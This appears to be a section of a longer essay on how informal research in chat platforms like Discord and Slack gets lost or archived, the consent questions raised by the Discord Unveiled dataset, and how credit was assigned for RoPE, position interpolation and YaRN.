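None of these studies randomly assigned research groups to chat or another medium. The Summer of Open AI Research could do this with little extra work. Its organizers could ask a random half of the projects to discuss experiment designs in shared documents, let the rest use Discord as usual, and have outside researchers judge the plans without knowing which medium each project had used. With 16 projects, the trial could detect only a large difference, but even that would add to the current evidence.

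## Why is research done in chat hard to find later, and what can preserve it?

Phang and colleagues called EleutherAI's discussions "publicly accessible and searchable", but only people who have joined the server can search them. A student who wonders whether anyone has tried an experiment will probably search the web, find nothing, and conclude that nobody has. If a group on Discord tried it in 2022 and gave up, the student may spend a month running into the same problems.

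### How a conversation goes missing

Search engines have normally been unable to open chat channels, whereas forum software such as Discourse detects search engines and sends them a simpler version of the interactive page people use. Discord is introducing web pages for its most public servers, which may include AI-written summaries and some messages, according to Southern (2026), in *Discord To Put Public Chats On Pages Search Engines Can Show*. Old messages don't qualify, so these pages will do little to help people find the discussions behind GPT-J.

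A link to a Discord message works only for members of the server, and it stops working for them too if the owner closes the server.

Even a reader who finds the right message may not understand it. EleutherAI's anniversary post includes the reply that started the project, "@Daj this but unironically", which is hard to understand without the message above it. Daj was Connor Leahy, who appears as "Connor" in messages further down the same page. Members in 2020 knew that, but a later reader has to work it out for him and everyone else who changed handles.

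Channels can also be deleted. The post reproduces Leahy's warning to copy anything worth keeping from a channel he was about to delete. His message now calls it "#deleted-channel", the label Discord substitutes once a channel is gone, so the channel's name is lost along with everything people wrote in it. It may have held only suggestions for the group's name. But whoever deletes a channel has to guess what people will want to know years later, and in July 2020 nobody expected historians to take an interest.

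The anniversary post preserved some messages by copying them onto a web page. Its writers picked the funny and momentous ones, so readers learn that Sid Black hated Mesh TensorFlow but not how the group chose its model sizes.

When people delete their Discord accounts, their messages stay but appear under the name "Deleted User". Under the terms that take effect on December 15, 2026, Discord can also close an account after more than two years of inactivity, and it can reclaim usernames. Many volunteers stay away that long. Their old messages might still explain an experiment, but a reader would have trouble finding out whom to ask about it.

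Plots are easier to lose than text. Since late 2023, Discord has put an expiry time on file links used outside its app. Someone who copies a discussion into a notebook, with links to the images, may find a week later that the text is still there but the plots no longer load.

### What Slack deletes and what Discord lets people copy

On a free Slack workspace, members can read and search only the last 90 days of messages, and Slack permanently deletes anything more than a year old, according to Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces*. Owners can have messages deleted after 90 days instead, but they can't keep them longer than a year. A team that starts a three-month project on a free workspace will therefore no longer be able to read its first discussions just as it begins to write up the results.

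Slack began permanently deleting old messages from free workspaces on August 26, 2024. Before that, it only hid them, so a group could read its whole history by upgrading to a paid plan. Upgrading now recovers at most the 275 days of messages between the two limits, and Slack's *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces* warns that nobody can restore messages after deletion. ASAP, the small accountability group whose members voted to stay on Slack, has lost its early progress reports if it never upgraded.

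Moving a decision into a canvas, Slack's built-in shared document, doesn't protect it on a free workspace, because the same time limits apply to canvases. However, free workspaces can export their data, so a group can avoid most of the loss if someone remembers to export a copy every two months and store it elsewhere.

Discord has no comparable time limit. A newcomer to a server can read everything in its public channels that nobody has deleted, as *Discord Unveiled* explains, even messages from years before they joined. But Discord offers no official way to export a channel. People can request a copy of their own data, which takes up to 30 days, but according to Discord's *What is a Data Package?*, it includes only the messages they sent. In the invented project channel, tern's package would contain the question about the loss but not kelp's answer, so the group would need packages from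 everyone who spoke to reconstruct that afternoon's conversation. Discord also supplies images as links and leaves out messages that the person has deleted.

Discord also restricts automatic copying. Its policy for developers of bots and other apps (Discord, 2024) repeats the scraping ban in Discord's terms and limits each app to the data it needs for its stated purpose. NetLab UFRJ's *Discord*, an assessment of how much data platforms make available, found no public mechanism for studying what users post. Discord's programming interface (API) is mainly for bots, which a server's admins have to approve.

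An admin could approve a bot whose stated purpose is to archive one project's channel. This appears to satisfy the rule about purpose, but the archiving may still count as scraping. Written consent from Discord would remove the doubt, but a small group of volunteers is unlikely to request it before saving a routine technical discussion.

### Two Slack communities that nearly lost their history

A platform can also change the terms for a particular community at short notice. Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across many computers, and for about a decade Slack gave the project a free, customized enterprise account. In June 2025, the project announced on its blog that this arrangement was ending and that its workspace would become an ordinary free one on June 20, days later. Members would then see only the last 90 days of history. The project urged people to save anything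 they needed from private channels and direct messages. It then reported in an update that Salesforce, Slack's parent company, would not downgrade the workspace after all.

Hack Club, a nonprofit that supports teenage programmers, had a similar scare that September. It had used Slack for about 11 years and was paying roughly $5,000 a year. Mahad Kalam of Hack Club wrote that Slack was now demanding $50,000 within a week and then $200,000 a year, and would otherwise shut off the workspace and delete its messages. Hack Club began preparing to move to Mattermost, an open-source chat program that it could run itself. After the post spread widely, Slack's chief executive intervened and the group was able to stay.

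Both communities kept their messages, but they were large and well known, and they complained in public. A reading group of forty people couldn't count on the same response. Slack offers nonprofits free or discounted upgrades, which protect a workspace's history while it stays on a paid plan. Hack Club's experience suggests that a group with a discount should still keep its own copy.

Kubernetes would have lost less than Hack Club if Slack had gone ahead. Its developers keep the code and proposals for major changes on GitHub, so it stood to lose mostly discussion and help for users. Hack Club's teenagers had built much of their community inside the workspace and had no equivalent record elsewhere.

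### Ways to keep a record

Researchers can preserve chat in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they keep and how much work they require.

| Method | What it keeps | Who does the work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post or paper | Conclusions and the main reasons for them | Somebody who took part | Hours or weeks of writing |
| Edited transcript | Nearly all of one discussion | Participants and an editor | Getting permission, editing, and a long read |
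| Published threads | Selected questions and answers | Admins and the people who wrote them | Gaps in the discussion, often no names |
| Forum beside the chat | Longer posts with public addresses | Everyone who posts there | Writing some things twice |
| Export | Everything in a channel on that day | An admin | Making copies regularly and sorting them later |
| Public archive on Zulip | Whole discussions, arranged by topic | Members name topics, and a program publishes them | Moving to another platform |

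A written summary is the most useful of these to a stranger, because the writer has sorted out who meant what. Phang and colleagues report that EleutherAI used its blog to document findings that it did not write up formally. Leo Gao's essay on scaling recorded ideas that had circulated among members for months. But people mostly write summaries when something has worked, and volunteers rarely want to spend more time writing up a failed experiment.

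A summary can be much shorter than a blog post. In the invented example, kelp could have added two sentences to the code repository: "The loss dropped at step 40,000 because the program restarted at the beginning of the dataset. We discarded everything after that and resumed from the last good checkpoint." Anybody searching for "loss", "restart" or "dataset" would then find the answer. Apache's projects similarly post decisions from chat to a mailing list, and Marin uses GitHub issues. Writing the summary takes a few minutes, but somebody has to notice that a decision has been made, which is easy to miss when people are arguing about something else, such as a conference deadline.

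### The MIRI transcripts

A summary is less suitable when people want to read the argument itself. In autumn 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, set up Discord channels for a series of debates. In the first, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and researcher Richard Ngo discussed how hard it would be to align a very capable AI system. Nate Soares moderated. Paul Christiano and several other researchers joined later conversations.

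MIRI published the transcripts on two forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, starting that November. According to the introduction, they were a complete record of several channels, with light editing. The editors corrected typos, added links and figures, and moved some messages so that each reply followed the remark it answered. They withheld the names of people who preferred not to be cited but cut nothing of substance. They also included summaries that Ngo and Soares had written in a shared document during the debate.

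The transcripts include details that either man would probably have left out of an essay, such as where one misunderstood the other and which examples failed to persuade. Readers can also quote and comment on a particular exchange, as with any other forum post. But the transcripts are very long, and a reader who wants only Ngo's main objection has to look for it among many digressions, though the summaries help.

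The method suited MIRI's debates because a few people were discussing one subject in channels created for it. EleutherAI's general channels, where several conversations overlap, would need far more editing, and an editor would have to contact dozens of people, some of whom left years ago. A research server could still use the method for an occasional important argument by opening a channel for it and agreeing beforehand to publish the result.

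### Threads, forums and exports

Some tools publish individual discussions without anyone having to edit a transcript. *Index Forum Content to 50x Your Discord Growth*, by happybeacon-37, announced one from CommunityOne, a company that promotes Discord communities. It would publish a discussion, without usernames, only if the server's owner and the post's author both agreed, and either could later withdraw permission. The title's claim of 50 times more traffic is advertising, but the basic idea is sensible, since an answer to a common question is useful even without the writer's name. Removing usernames would do more harm to a discussion of a new research idea, because readers couldn't ask the writer about it or tell whether three messages of agreement came from different people.

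A forum avoids the conversion because people know before they post that outsiders can find what they write. The hard part is getting them to post there, as at Nous Research. A group that already talks all day on Discord has little reason to repeat itself there. A forum works better if a group reserves it for something specific, such as experiment plans that people need a few days to consider.

Exports preserve the most for the least effort, and they need little storage. The full *Discord Unveiled* dataset is 118 gigabytes compressed, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online*. That is less than 60 bytes per message. At that rate, the text of an average server in the dataset, with about 650,000 messages, would fit in roughly 37 megabytes. Images would need much more space.

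But a file of 650,000 messages is hard to read. An export keeps a copy of the group's messages in case the originals are deleted, and lets someone write a history later. It helps outsiders only if the group publishes it, and the people who wrote the messages may object to that.

### How the Lean community made its chat public

Users of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, have gone furthest toward making chat itself a lasting record. They hold their discussions on Zulip, where every message in a channel belongs to a named topic. Someone who asks about a failed proof gives the question a title, and the replies stay together under it even when other conversations are going on, so later readers don't have to separate overlapping discussions.

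The community also publishes an archive of its public channels as web pages. A program regularly copies new messages and builds a page for each topic, which people can read without an account and search engines can index. The argument about AI-written contributions to mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, took place in this chat, so anyone can read the proposal, objections and revisions in order and see who wrote each message.

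Zulip's software is open source, so a community can move its history to its own machine if the company changes its terms. The company hosts many open-source and academic groups for free. The remaining difficulty is mostly habit, since everyone has to choose a sensible topic name and moderators have to move messages when a conversation changes subject. EleutherAI would also have to persuade thousands of people to open another account, and might lose the casual visitors who already use Discord for something else.

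Even with this archive, newcomers have to read through old conversations, which Rothgang complained about in the mathlib discussion. A public, well-organized record lets people find an old argument, but someone still has to write down what the group decided.

### Did the people in the channel agree to this?

Archiving also raises the question of consent, which became a public dispute after 15 researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil released the dataset described in *Discord Unveiled*. It contained 2,052,206,308 messages sent by 4,735,057 users between May 2015 and December 2024. Bots wrote about 18% of the messages. The researchers wanted to help others study subjects such as online communities, political debate and mental health.

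To hide people's identities, they replaced each username with an invented one, removed display names, and put every user's ID number through a hash function, which turns any input into a string of characters and is very hard to reverse. The same ID always gives the same string, so a reader can follow one person through many conversations without knowing who it is.

People could still be identified despite these steps. Discord members can look up one another's IDs, and *Discord Unveiled* mentions no secret value added before hashing. Without one, anyone who knows a person's ID could hash it and search the dataset for the result. The message text is a bigger problem because the researchers replaced only the IDs in it, so a signature, a workplace or a link to somebody's own project would remain. *Discord Unveiled* acknowledges that no method can guarantee anonymity in data with so much context.

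A reader could also join the original server and search for an unusual sentence. *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026), a smaller study of one server's public channels, acknowledges that people could find its subjects this way while their posts remain public. This would be particularly easy on a research server, because perhaps only a few people in the world are discussing the same bug in the same model.

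A Discord spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online* said that user accounts had scraped widely accessible servers without permission. The spokesperson acknowledged the efforts to protect people's identities but said the collection still broke Discord's rules. The researchers had already defended the project in their paper, arguing that the servers were explicitly public under terms every user accepts and that the collection followed Discord's API guidelines. Discord has the stronger case on whether the collection broke its rules, because its ban on mining or scraping was in force when the researchers collected the messages in December 2024 and January 2025.

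Accepting the terms of service is weak evidence that people had consented. 404 Media pointed out that almost nobody reads such agreements, that many Discord users are children or teenagers, and that a chatroom feels much less public than Twitter or Reddit. Greenhalgh (2025), a researcher who shared the article on a blog under the same title, admitted that the dataset would once have seemed interesting. Greenhalgh had built a career on similar methods but now found them uncomfortably close to surveillance.

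A project channel may have only six regular writers, so a moderator can ask each of them for consent to preserve their discussions. The usual objection, that there are too many people to ask, is reasonable for a study that needs a cross-section of strangers but applies much less to a research group preserving its own chat. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat on a gaming platform, cites earlier work in which researchers who sought consent in chatrooms either got banned or received too few agreements for a representative sample. It adds that contacting its 105,214 users afterward could have exposed their identities.

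People also can't easily take back a message once others have copied it. Deleting it from Discord today won't remove it from a file someone downloaded in 2025. Zenodo, which hosted the dataset, temporarily suspended downloads at the request of the program chairs of ICWSM, a conference on social media research, but by then a copy was on the Internet Archive.

The dataset was compiled far more carefully than some other collections. In 2024, a service called Spy.pet used bots to archive whole servers, including some that were not public, without hiding anyone's name. Discord banned accounts connected with it within days of 404 Media's report. Around the time of the Brazilian release, a programmer launched Searchcord, which let people look through chat histories with the original names. Members of a research server who object to archiving may have services like these in mind, even if the organizers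 only want to save a channel about model training.

### Asking first or letting people object

CommunityOne's plan requires people to opt in. Parrish (2026) reports in *Some Discord Server Messages Are About To Show Up In Web Search* that Discord's search pages include messages from listed servers unless admins opt out.

An opt-out archive is much fuller than an opt-in one, partly because many people never hear that they have a choice. In *Show HN*, a discussion of a free archive of public Discord servers, one critic called the opt-out button a "fig leaf", arguing that nearly everyone affected would never learn that the archive existed. This objection is strong when a stranger builds an archive from thousands of servers, but weaker when a group announces its own archive in the channel where people are talking.

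The organizers of a research server could therefore ask people to opt in before publishing their old messages, and let them opt out for new ones. For old conversations, they would ask the main participants and leave out or paraphrase messages from anyone they couldn't reach. For new projects, they could post a notice at the top of the channel saying that the group will publish the channel, when, and under what names. People could then discuss private matters elsewhere.

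Even under a fair policy, a server could lose the relaxed tone that Phang and colleagues valued. A student might be less willing to share a failed experiment if an employer could find every wrong guess by searching for the student's handle. People in the Lean community hold serious discussions in an indexed chat, but we can't tell from this how many others read the notice and decided to say nothing. Publishing selected channels after a delay seems better for most research groups than publishing everything immediately.

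### Can a language model write the summary?

Most of these methods depend on somebody finding time to write or edit, and language models can now do much of that work. A model can read a month of messages in a few minutes and draft a page on what the group tried, what failed and what it decided. It can also include phrases that the members didn't use, such as "sudden drop in training loss" in a summary of the invented restart bug, which would help a reader who searched for that phrase.

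This makes it practical to record small failures, which people rarely think are worth a blog post. It also helps with the problem Rothgang raised, since a newcomer can read twelve monthly summaries more easily than a year of chat.

The main danger in summarizing chat with a model is that the summary may read well but get the facts wrong. For example, bmk once joked that EleutherAI was "now rebranding as GooseAI". A summary that treated this as fact would report a name change, and the later service called GooseAI might seem to confirm it. The readers who most need a summary were not in the chat at the time, so they might miss an error that members who were would spot immediately.

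Smaller errors would be harder to catch. A model might write that the group "found" the cause of a bug when one person had only guessed and nobody had replied. It might also leave out the newcomer's question and credit the whole discovery to kelp, who wrote the longest message. Someone from the project therefore has to check the draft. Correcting a page may take ten minutes, which is much less to ask of a volunteer than writing one.

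The group should also keep the messages the summary relies on. A free Slack workspace hides messages after 90 days and deletes them after a year, and then nobody can check whether the model summarized them accurately. Linking each claim to its source helps only readers who can open the link, so a public summary needs short quotations, used with the writers' permission.

Automatic summaries don't remove the need for consent either. A summary can reveal a private remark without quoting it, especially if the model has read both open and closed channels. Admins should give the model access only to channels they would be willing to publish. Discord's developer policy forbids training AI models on message content without permission. Summarizing a channel isn't training on it, but admins need to check what the model's supplier does with the text.

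Discord's plan to put AI summaries on public web pages may make these summaries common before research groups have decided how to check them. Outsiders could at least use them to find out that a server has discussed a subject, which most people can't do now. For the details of an experiment, it would be much safer to rely on a page that a project member has read and corrected.

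## Who gets credit for an idea that first circulated informally?

A saved conversation can also show who had an idea first. Between 2021 and 2023, people on blogs, Reddit and GitHub worked out a series of changes to how language models keep track of word order, and readers can still trace nearly every step. EleutherAI first tested somebody else's idea and later helped explain what others had built on it.

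### Rotary embeddings, from a Chinese blog to GPT-J

A language model uses attention to compare the tokens in a text and set how much each affects the others. The comparison doesn't depend on their order, so developers have to supply each token's position. One simple way is to give every position its own list of numbers and add it to the list that represents the token. But the model then has to learn about positions 3 and 103 separately, although the distance between two tokens is usually what matters.

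Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, marks a position by rotation instead. To compare two tokens, the model produces a list of numbers called a query for one and a list called a key for the other. RoPE takes these numbers two at a time, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle θ for every position from the start of the text. If θ were 10 degrees, the arrows at positions 3 and 5 would turn by 30 and 50 degrees, and those at positions 103 and 105 by 1,030 and 1,050. The difference is 20 degrees both times. For a query arrow of length |q| at position m and a key arrow of length |k| at position n, the contribution to the attention score is

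|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where φ is the angle between the arrows before RoPE turns them. The positions enter only through m − n, the distance between the tokens.

A single angle would not be enough, because an arrow turning 10 degrees at a time is back where it started after 36 tokens. RoPE therefore gives each pair of numbers its own speed:

θ_d = b^(−2d/|D|)

Here |D| is the length of the list, d counts the pairs from zero, and b, called the base, is normally 10,000. In a list of 128 numbers, the fastest arrow takes about six tokens to turn once and the slowest takes about 54,000.

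Jianlin Su developed rotary position embedding (RoPE) in a series of posts on a Chinese-language blog in early 2021. Members of EleutherAI read them and were curious how a method derived from first principles would compare with existing ones. In *Rotary Embeddings* (2021), EleutherAI explained RoPE in English to bring it to wider academic attention, noting that it already interested some Chinese researchers. Many members at first asked how it differed from the sine and cosine waves in the original transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer adds those waves to a token's numbers, while RoPE multiplies the numbers by them. *Rotary Embeddings* does not identify who found Su's blog or mention Discord, but it cites the web addresses of two of Su's posts, with an access date of April 18, 2021.

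EleutherAI then tested the idea by training small models that marked positions in different ways. After about 30 billion tokens, the model with RoPE had a loss of 2.759 on text kept out of training, compared with 2.809 for the learned positions of GPT-3 and 2.801 for the relative positions of T5, a Google model. RoPE's perplexity, the measure used to test the tuned lens, was therefore 4 to 5% lower. In models roughly ten times larger, trained on the Pile, RoPE again had the lowest loss, at 2.173, compared with 2.240 for learned positions and 2.223 for T5's relative positions. It slowed training by only 1 to 3%.

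The post reports one result for each method, so readers can't tell how much the losses would vary if someone repeated the training. But the methods rank in the same order at both model sizes, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The post is also a little careless, giving the small models 125 million parameters in the text and 150 million in a table.

At the end of the post, EleutherAI told readers to cite the paper by Su and four colleagues for RoPE, and gave a separate citation for the post itself. This mattered because few English-speaking researchers would have read Su's blog, so many could have come to think of RoPE as EleutherAI's invention. GPT-J used RoPE within weeks, and Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA adopted it later.

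Even careful writers can make citation errors. EleutherAI's original post gave the correct year for Su's paper, but its new post on the subject about two years later gave 2020 in the opening sentence and 2022 in the reference list.

### Two discoveries of position interpolation

Meta trained the original LLaMA models on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and the models broke down on anything much longer. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) reported in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* that the smallest model's perplexity jumped from about 7 to more than 1,000. The four researchers, all at Meta, explained this by treating the attention score as a sum of waves, which can stay small for every distance between tokens seen in training and become enormous just beyond. More than 10,000 batches of further training on long texts increased the length the model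 could use only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

Position interpolation avoids unfamiliar positions by squeezing the new ones into the old range. If L is the original length and L′ the new one, the model replaces each position m with

m/s, where s = L′/L

To go from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, s is 4, so position 6,000 becomes 1,500 and position 6,001 becomes 1,500.25. The model was not trained on fractional positions, but RoPE can turn an arrow by any angle, and the score can't stray far between two whole positions where it is known to be well behaved. Chen and colleagues calculated that the limit on the score's error was about 600 times smaller than the limit for positions outside the old range. After only 1,000 steps of further training, the smallest LLaMA model handled 32,768 tokens with a perplexity of 6.77 on a collection of books, better than the original model's 7.20 at its normal length.

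A developer known only as kaiokendev had made the same change while training a LLaMA-based model called SuperHOT, and described it on a personal blog in June 2023. The post covers the failed attempts in unusual detail. kaiokendev tried assigning random positions and shifting all the positions along, but neither worked. Another attempt produced a story that began with a sunset and decayed into repeating the words "The Journal" and the number 1. A talk by the researcher Ofir Press then led kaiokendev to suspect that models memorize particular positions instead of learning what distance means. Giving several neighboring tokens the same position worked, and kaiokendev then reduced the idea to one line of code that multiplied positions by 1/4. kaiokendev chose that number after noticing that OpenAI kept making its models' context four times longer.

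Neither side seems to have known about the other's work until late. Chen and colleagues wrote that they learned of the blog post right before releasing their paper, and they credited it along with a Reddit post and a GitHub discussion where others had taken it up. On June 27, kaiokendev added a note that Meta had concurrently found the same property, and recommended the paper for its experiments and its explanation of why the method works.

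*Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) credits position interpolation to both kaiokendev and Chen and colleagues, but other papers mention only Chen and colleagues when they introduce the method. A paper is easier to find than an informal post and looks more respectable in a reference list.

### A formula worked out over lunch

Position interpolation slows every arrow equally, including the fast ones that help a model tell neighboring words apart. Another pseudonymous developer, bloc97, suggested a remedy on Reddit soon after the Meta paper appeared. The post, *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, draws on neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. According to this theory, networks struggle with fine detail if their input contains nothing that changes quickly. So bloc97 left the positions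 alone and raised the base:

b′ = b · s^(|D|/(|D| − 2))

For s = 4 and 128 dimensions, the exponent is 128/126, and the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,890. The fastest arrow still turns at its original speed. The slowest turns at a quarter of its original speed, as it would under position interpolation, and an arrow in the middle turns at about half its original speed.

The change took three lines of code, which bloc97 shared in a notebook. A graph of results on 40 prompts, each more than 12,000 tokens long, showed that the new version extended LLaMA's context length with much less loss of quality than plain interpolation, without further training. bloc97 also gave a 30-billion-parameter model the text of the Meta paper and asked about it. The model correctly answered that the final training took 1,000 steps but garbled the factor of 600.

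The post was informal even for Reddit. bloc97 had derived the formula "during lunch", was "too lazy to write a blog post", and thanked the people behind SuperHOT for the inspiration. The post also predicted that the method would do even better with further training, which bloc97 could not afford to test. But Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) found in *YaRN* that after such training the method gave poorer results than position interpolation, because it pushes some arrows slightly past the angles they reached in the original training. The mistaken prediction is still up on Reddit and in a copy that someone posted on Lemmy, a network of similar forums.

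Another Reddit user, emozilla, proposed letting s depend on the length of the text so far. With LLaMA, s would stay at 1 until the text passed 2,048 tokens and reach 1.5 at 3,072. Short texts would then lose nothing, and longer ones would get only as much squeezing as they needed.

### A correction in a pull request, and the paper that collected everything

bloc97 corrected the formula's weakness in a GitHub pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that others can inspect before accepting it. The correction, called "NTK-by-parts", treats arrows differently according to how often they turn within the original length. An arrow's new speed is

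(1 − γ) · θ/s + γ · θ

An arrow that turns less than once has a γ of 0 and slows by the full factor s, while one that turns more than 32 times has a γ of 1 and keeps its speed. Between those limits, γ rises linearly. An arrow that turns 16.5 times is halfway between them, so its γ is 0.5, and with s = 4 it would keep 62.5% of its speed. Peng and colleagues found the limits of 1 and 32 by experimenting on LLaMA models, and expected other models to need different ones.

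The YaRN paper gave what it calls a complete account of these "previous unpublished works" and added one more adjustment. Attention divides its scores by a fixed number before turning them into weights. YaRN also divides them by a temperature t, chosen so that

√(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1

For s = 4, the scores become about 30% larger, which focuses the model's attention more sharply on the tokens that matter. Peng and colleagues found the formula by trying different values and fitting a curve, and have no theory that predicts it.

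YaRN needed a tenth of the training tokens and 2.5 times fewer steps than earlier methods. With 600 steps on passages of about 64,000 tokens, Peng and colleagues extended a Llama 2 model's context window from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens, twice the length of those passages. Extending the window made at least the older LLaMA worse at short questions. After YaRN extended its window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 35.7% to 30.0%. With plain position interpolation, it fell to 25.9%, about the score expected from guessing among four answers.

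Outside researchers confirmed part of this in *PoSE* (2023), a paper on training models for long texts with less compute. In their tests, the "NTK-aware" version got sharply worse at 16,000 tokens, while YaRN kept improving.

Even the formal record contains an error. The main text of the YaRN paper gives position interpolation as s · m, which would stretch the positions instead of compressing them. The paper's appendix and EleutherAI's blog give the correct formula.

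### Where the ideas went

Companies had begun to use the Reddit methods before the YaRN paper was finished. Peng and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen 7B used a version of emozilla's method and Meta's Code Llama used bloc97's. By September 2025, according to the blog post *How LLMs Scaled from 512 to 2M Context* (2025), developers had used YaRN to extend the context windows of Qwen, DeepSeek, LLaMA and OpenAI's gpt-oss. That list is secondhand and doesn't distinguish between versions of each model, so it is better evidence that YaRN spread widely than that any particular model uses it unchanged.

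After English-speaking developers built on Su's Chinese blog, Su used it to explain position interpolation and the "NTK-aware" method, which had been described in a Reddit post, to Chinese readers. In an English translation of the blog posts, Su praises how cleverly the NTK-aware method spreads the crowding across every dimension.

The problem is still unsolved. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, a 2026 ICLR paper, describes RoPE as widely adopted but finds that it breaks down beyond the training length. Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* proposes a more drastic solution, which is to use RoPE to help a model learn and then remove it after training.

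### What made these steps possible to cite

| Step | Who | First public place | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Jianlin Su | Chinese-language blog | Marks position by rotation |
| Position interpolation | kaiokendev and, separately, Chen and colleagues | Personal blog; paper | Divides every position by s |
| "NTK-aware" | bloc97 | Reddit | Raises the base |
| Dynamic scaling | emozilla | Reddit | Lets s grow with the text |
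| "NTK-by-parts" | bloc97 | GitHub pull request | Slows mainly the slower arrows |
| YaRN | Peng and colleagues | Paper | Adds a temperature |

Each of these contributions has a public web address, so Peng and colleagues could list a Reddit post and a pull request among their references as they would a journal article. They cited bloc97 and emozilla by handle. A reader who doubts the history can open the posts and check the formulas rather than rely on the researchers' memories or screenshots.

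bloc97 didn't need a polished text to get credit. The idea appeared in a single Reddit post, with an apology for its length, but the post included a formula, a test and working code, so others could see exactly what bloc97 had contributed, including the part that turned out to be wrong.

The surviving record can't show whether the research happened only on blogs, Reddit and GitHub or also in chat. None of these accounts describes a step that took place on Discord, but a conversation there would have had no address to cite, and a history based on linkable sources will always make linkable places look more important. One of the four YaRN researchers, Honglu Fan, was affiliated with EleutherAI, and two worked at Nous Research. They may well have talked on a server, or by email, or not at all until they had a draft.

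Handles make the record harder to follow. The contact addresses on the YaRN paper begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", and a Hugging Face profile connects emozilla with Jeffrey Quesnelle. *PoSE* credits the "NTK-aware" work to Peng and Quesnelle by their legal names, so the handle bloc97 doesn't appear in its references. Readers need to know which handle belongs to which person to recognize that citations using a handle and citations using a legal name refer to the same person's work.

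These papers identify kaiokendev only by that handle. On Hugging Face, emozilla opened a discussion called "Work on a paper" on one of kaiokendev's model pages. Whatever came of that, kaiokendev is not an author of the YaRN paper, though its references credit Quesnelle, Enrico Shippole and "Kaiokendev", in quotation marks, with an earlier model that used position interpolation. A pseudonymous researcher can thus build a reputation among people who know the handle, but may have to reveal their real name to use that reputation when applying for a job.

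### Random rotations and credit by hand

A more recent extension of RoPE did involve a chat. In 2025, several people were discussing how to use RoPE for images, where a position has both horizontal and vertical parts. The common method, axial RoPE, gives half the arrows the horizontal position and the other half the vertical one. As a result, when a model should attend to only one pixel, it also attends to a cross-shaped area made up of the pixels in the same row and column.

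The reason is easiest to see for a pixel directly above the target. It has the same horizontal position, so half the arrows match perfectly. If the others cancel out, the pixel still gets half of the maximum score. Jerry Xiong discovered that the cross disappears if each arrow measures position along its own randomly chosen direction. For a pixel at p, the angle of arrow i becomes

ωᵢ (uᵢ · p)

where uᵢ is the arrow's direction, ωᵢ is its speed, and the dot means that only the distance along that direction counts. Away from the target, the arrows now agree only by chance. With 64 arrows, the average of such unrelated values would typically be within about a tenth of zero. Choosing the directions works better still, and a good choice is to turn each one about 111 degrees from the last, an angle based on the golden ratio.

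*Multidimensional RoPE*, a post by one of the participants, says the ideas came out of "an ML research group chat" but doesn't name the platform. It gives Xiong most of the credit and links to Xiong's post, a post by a writer called nor that derives RoPE from three simple requirements, and a mathematical appendix by Kevin Yin.

Yin's appendix, NovelAI's *Why random rotations are good for RoPE*, credits contributors even more carefully. Xiong thinks the method works by covering all directions evenly, while Yin thinks it works by keeping the arrows from lining up. Yet Yin gives most of the credit to Xiong's picture of the vanishing cross, comparing it to the work of Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray images helped Watson and Crick find the structure of DNA. Yin also names the person who made an interactive chart, credits Anthropic's Claude Code with the visualizations, and takes the blame for a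 wrong factor of two in Xiong's version. According to Yin, Xiong's post cites similar earlier methods, but the discovery did not come from them.

Readers could not have worked out most of this from the mathematics, so they have to rely on the memory and goodwill of someone who was there and wrote it down. Yin's account is fairly convincing because Yin had no obvious reason to flatter Xiong, and the other participant's account agrees about who deserved most of the credit. But both writers belonged to the same circle, and neither reproduced the conversation.

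For further discussion, Yin directs readers to EleutherAI's Discord server or to an email address that would work for only a month. Of these two options, only the server remains for a reader who finds a mistake after that month. Any corrections may end up in chat instead of beside the article.

The method's name is also unsettled. The participant reports that people call it Golden RoPE, Uniform RoPE or IsotRoPE, and Yin uses "Golden Gate RoPE". Someone who searches for one name may miss posts that use the others, and could honestly believe that nobody had published the idea.

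### What EleutherAI does about scooping

Scooping is when someone else publishes an idea or result that a researcher had first. Phang and colleagues considered it a significant concern for EleutherAI because anyone can read the server and AI researchers publish quickly. They worried most about industry laboratories and well-funded academic groups, which can carry out some ideas faster than volunteers. For example, a volunteer may need a month to find GPUs for an experiment that a company researcher can start the same day they read about it on the server.

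They don't describe a particular case, so their account shows that members feared scooping but not how often it happened. Scooping would be hard to count because the members most likely to notice a similar paper are those who had the same idea, and they also have the most reason to think the idea was theirs.

Phang and colleagues admit that citing their own tweets and writing blog posts does not always correct the public record. Their example is an odd choice, a tweet in which Biderman jokes that EleutherAI "sure hypes rotary embeddings a lot". The tweet could help show that EleutherAI promoted RoPE early, but not that its members invented it. They had been scrupulous about crediting Su.

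A tweet records a date and a name, but often contains too little detail to establish what the writer knew at the time. bloc97's Reddit post was much better evidence because other people could run the code. A group that wants to protect its claim to an idea could publish a short note with the idea, one test, and the names or handles of those who worked on it. This takes an hour or two, and the group can say in the note that the result is preliminary. But publishing also reveals the idea to the well-equipped competitors that Phang and colleagues worried about, and the note is easier for them to follow than a week of chat.

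Phang and colleagues decided that losing some credit was "an acceptable sacrifice" for the benefits of working in public. This makes sense for EleutherAI as a group because its founders wanted capable models and methods to be widely available. When a company copies a technique, the group loses some recognition but may still achieve that goal. When Google adopted GPT-J's faster layer design, EleutherAI's researchers could at least point to the public code.

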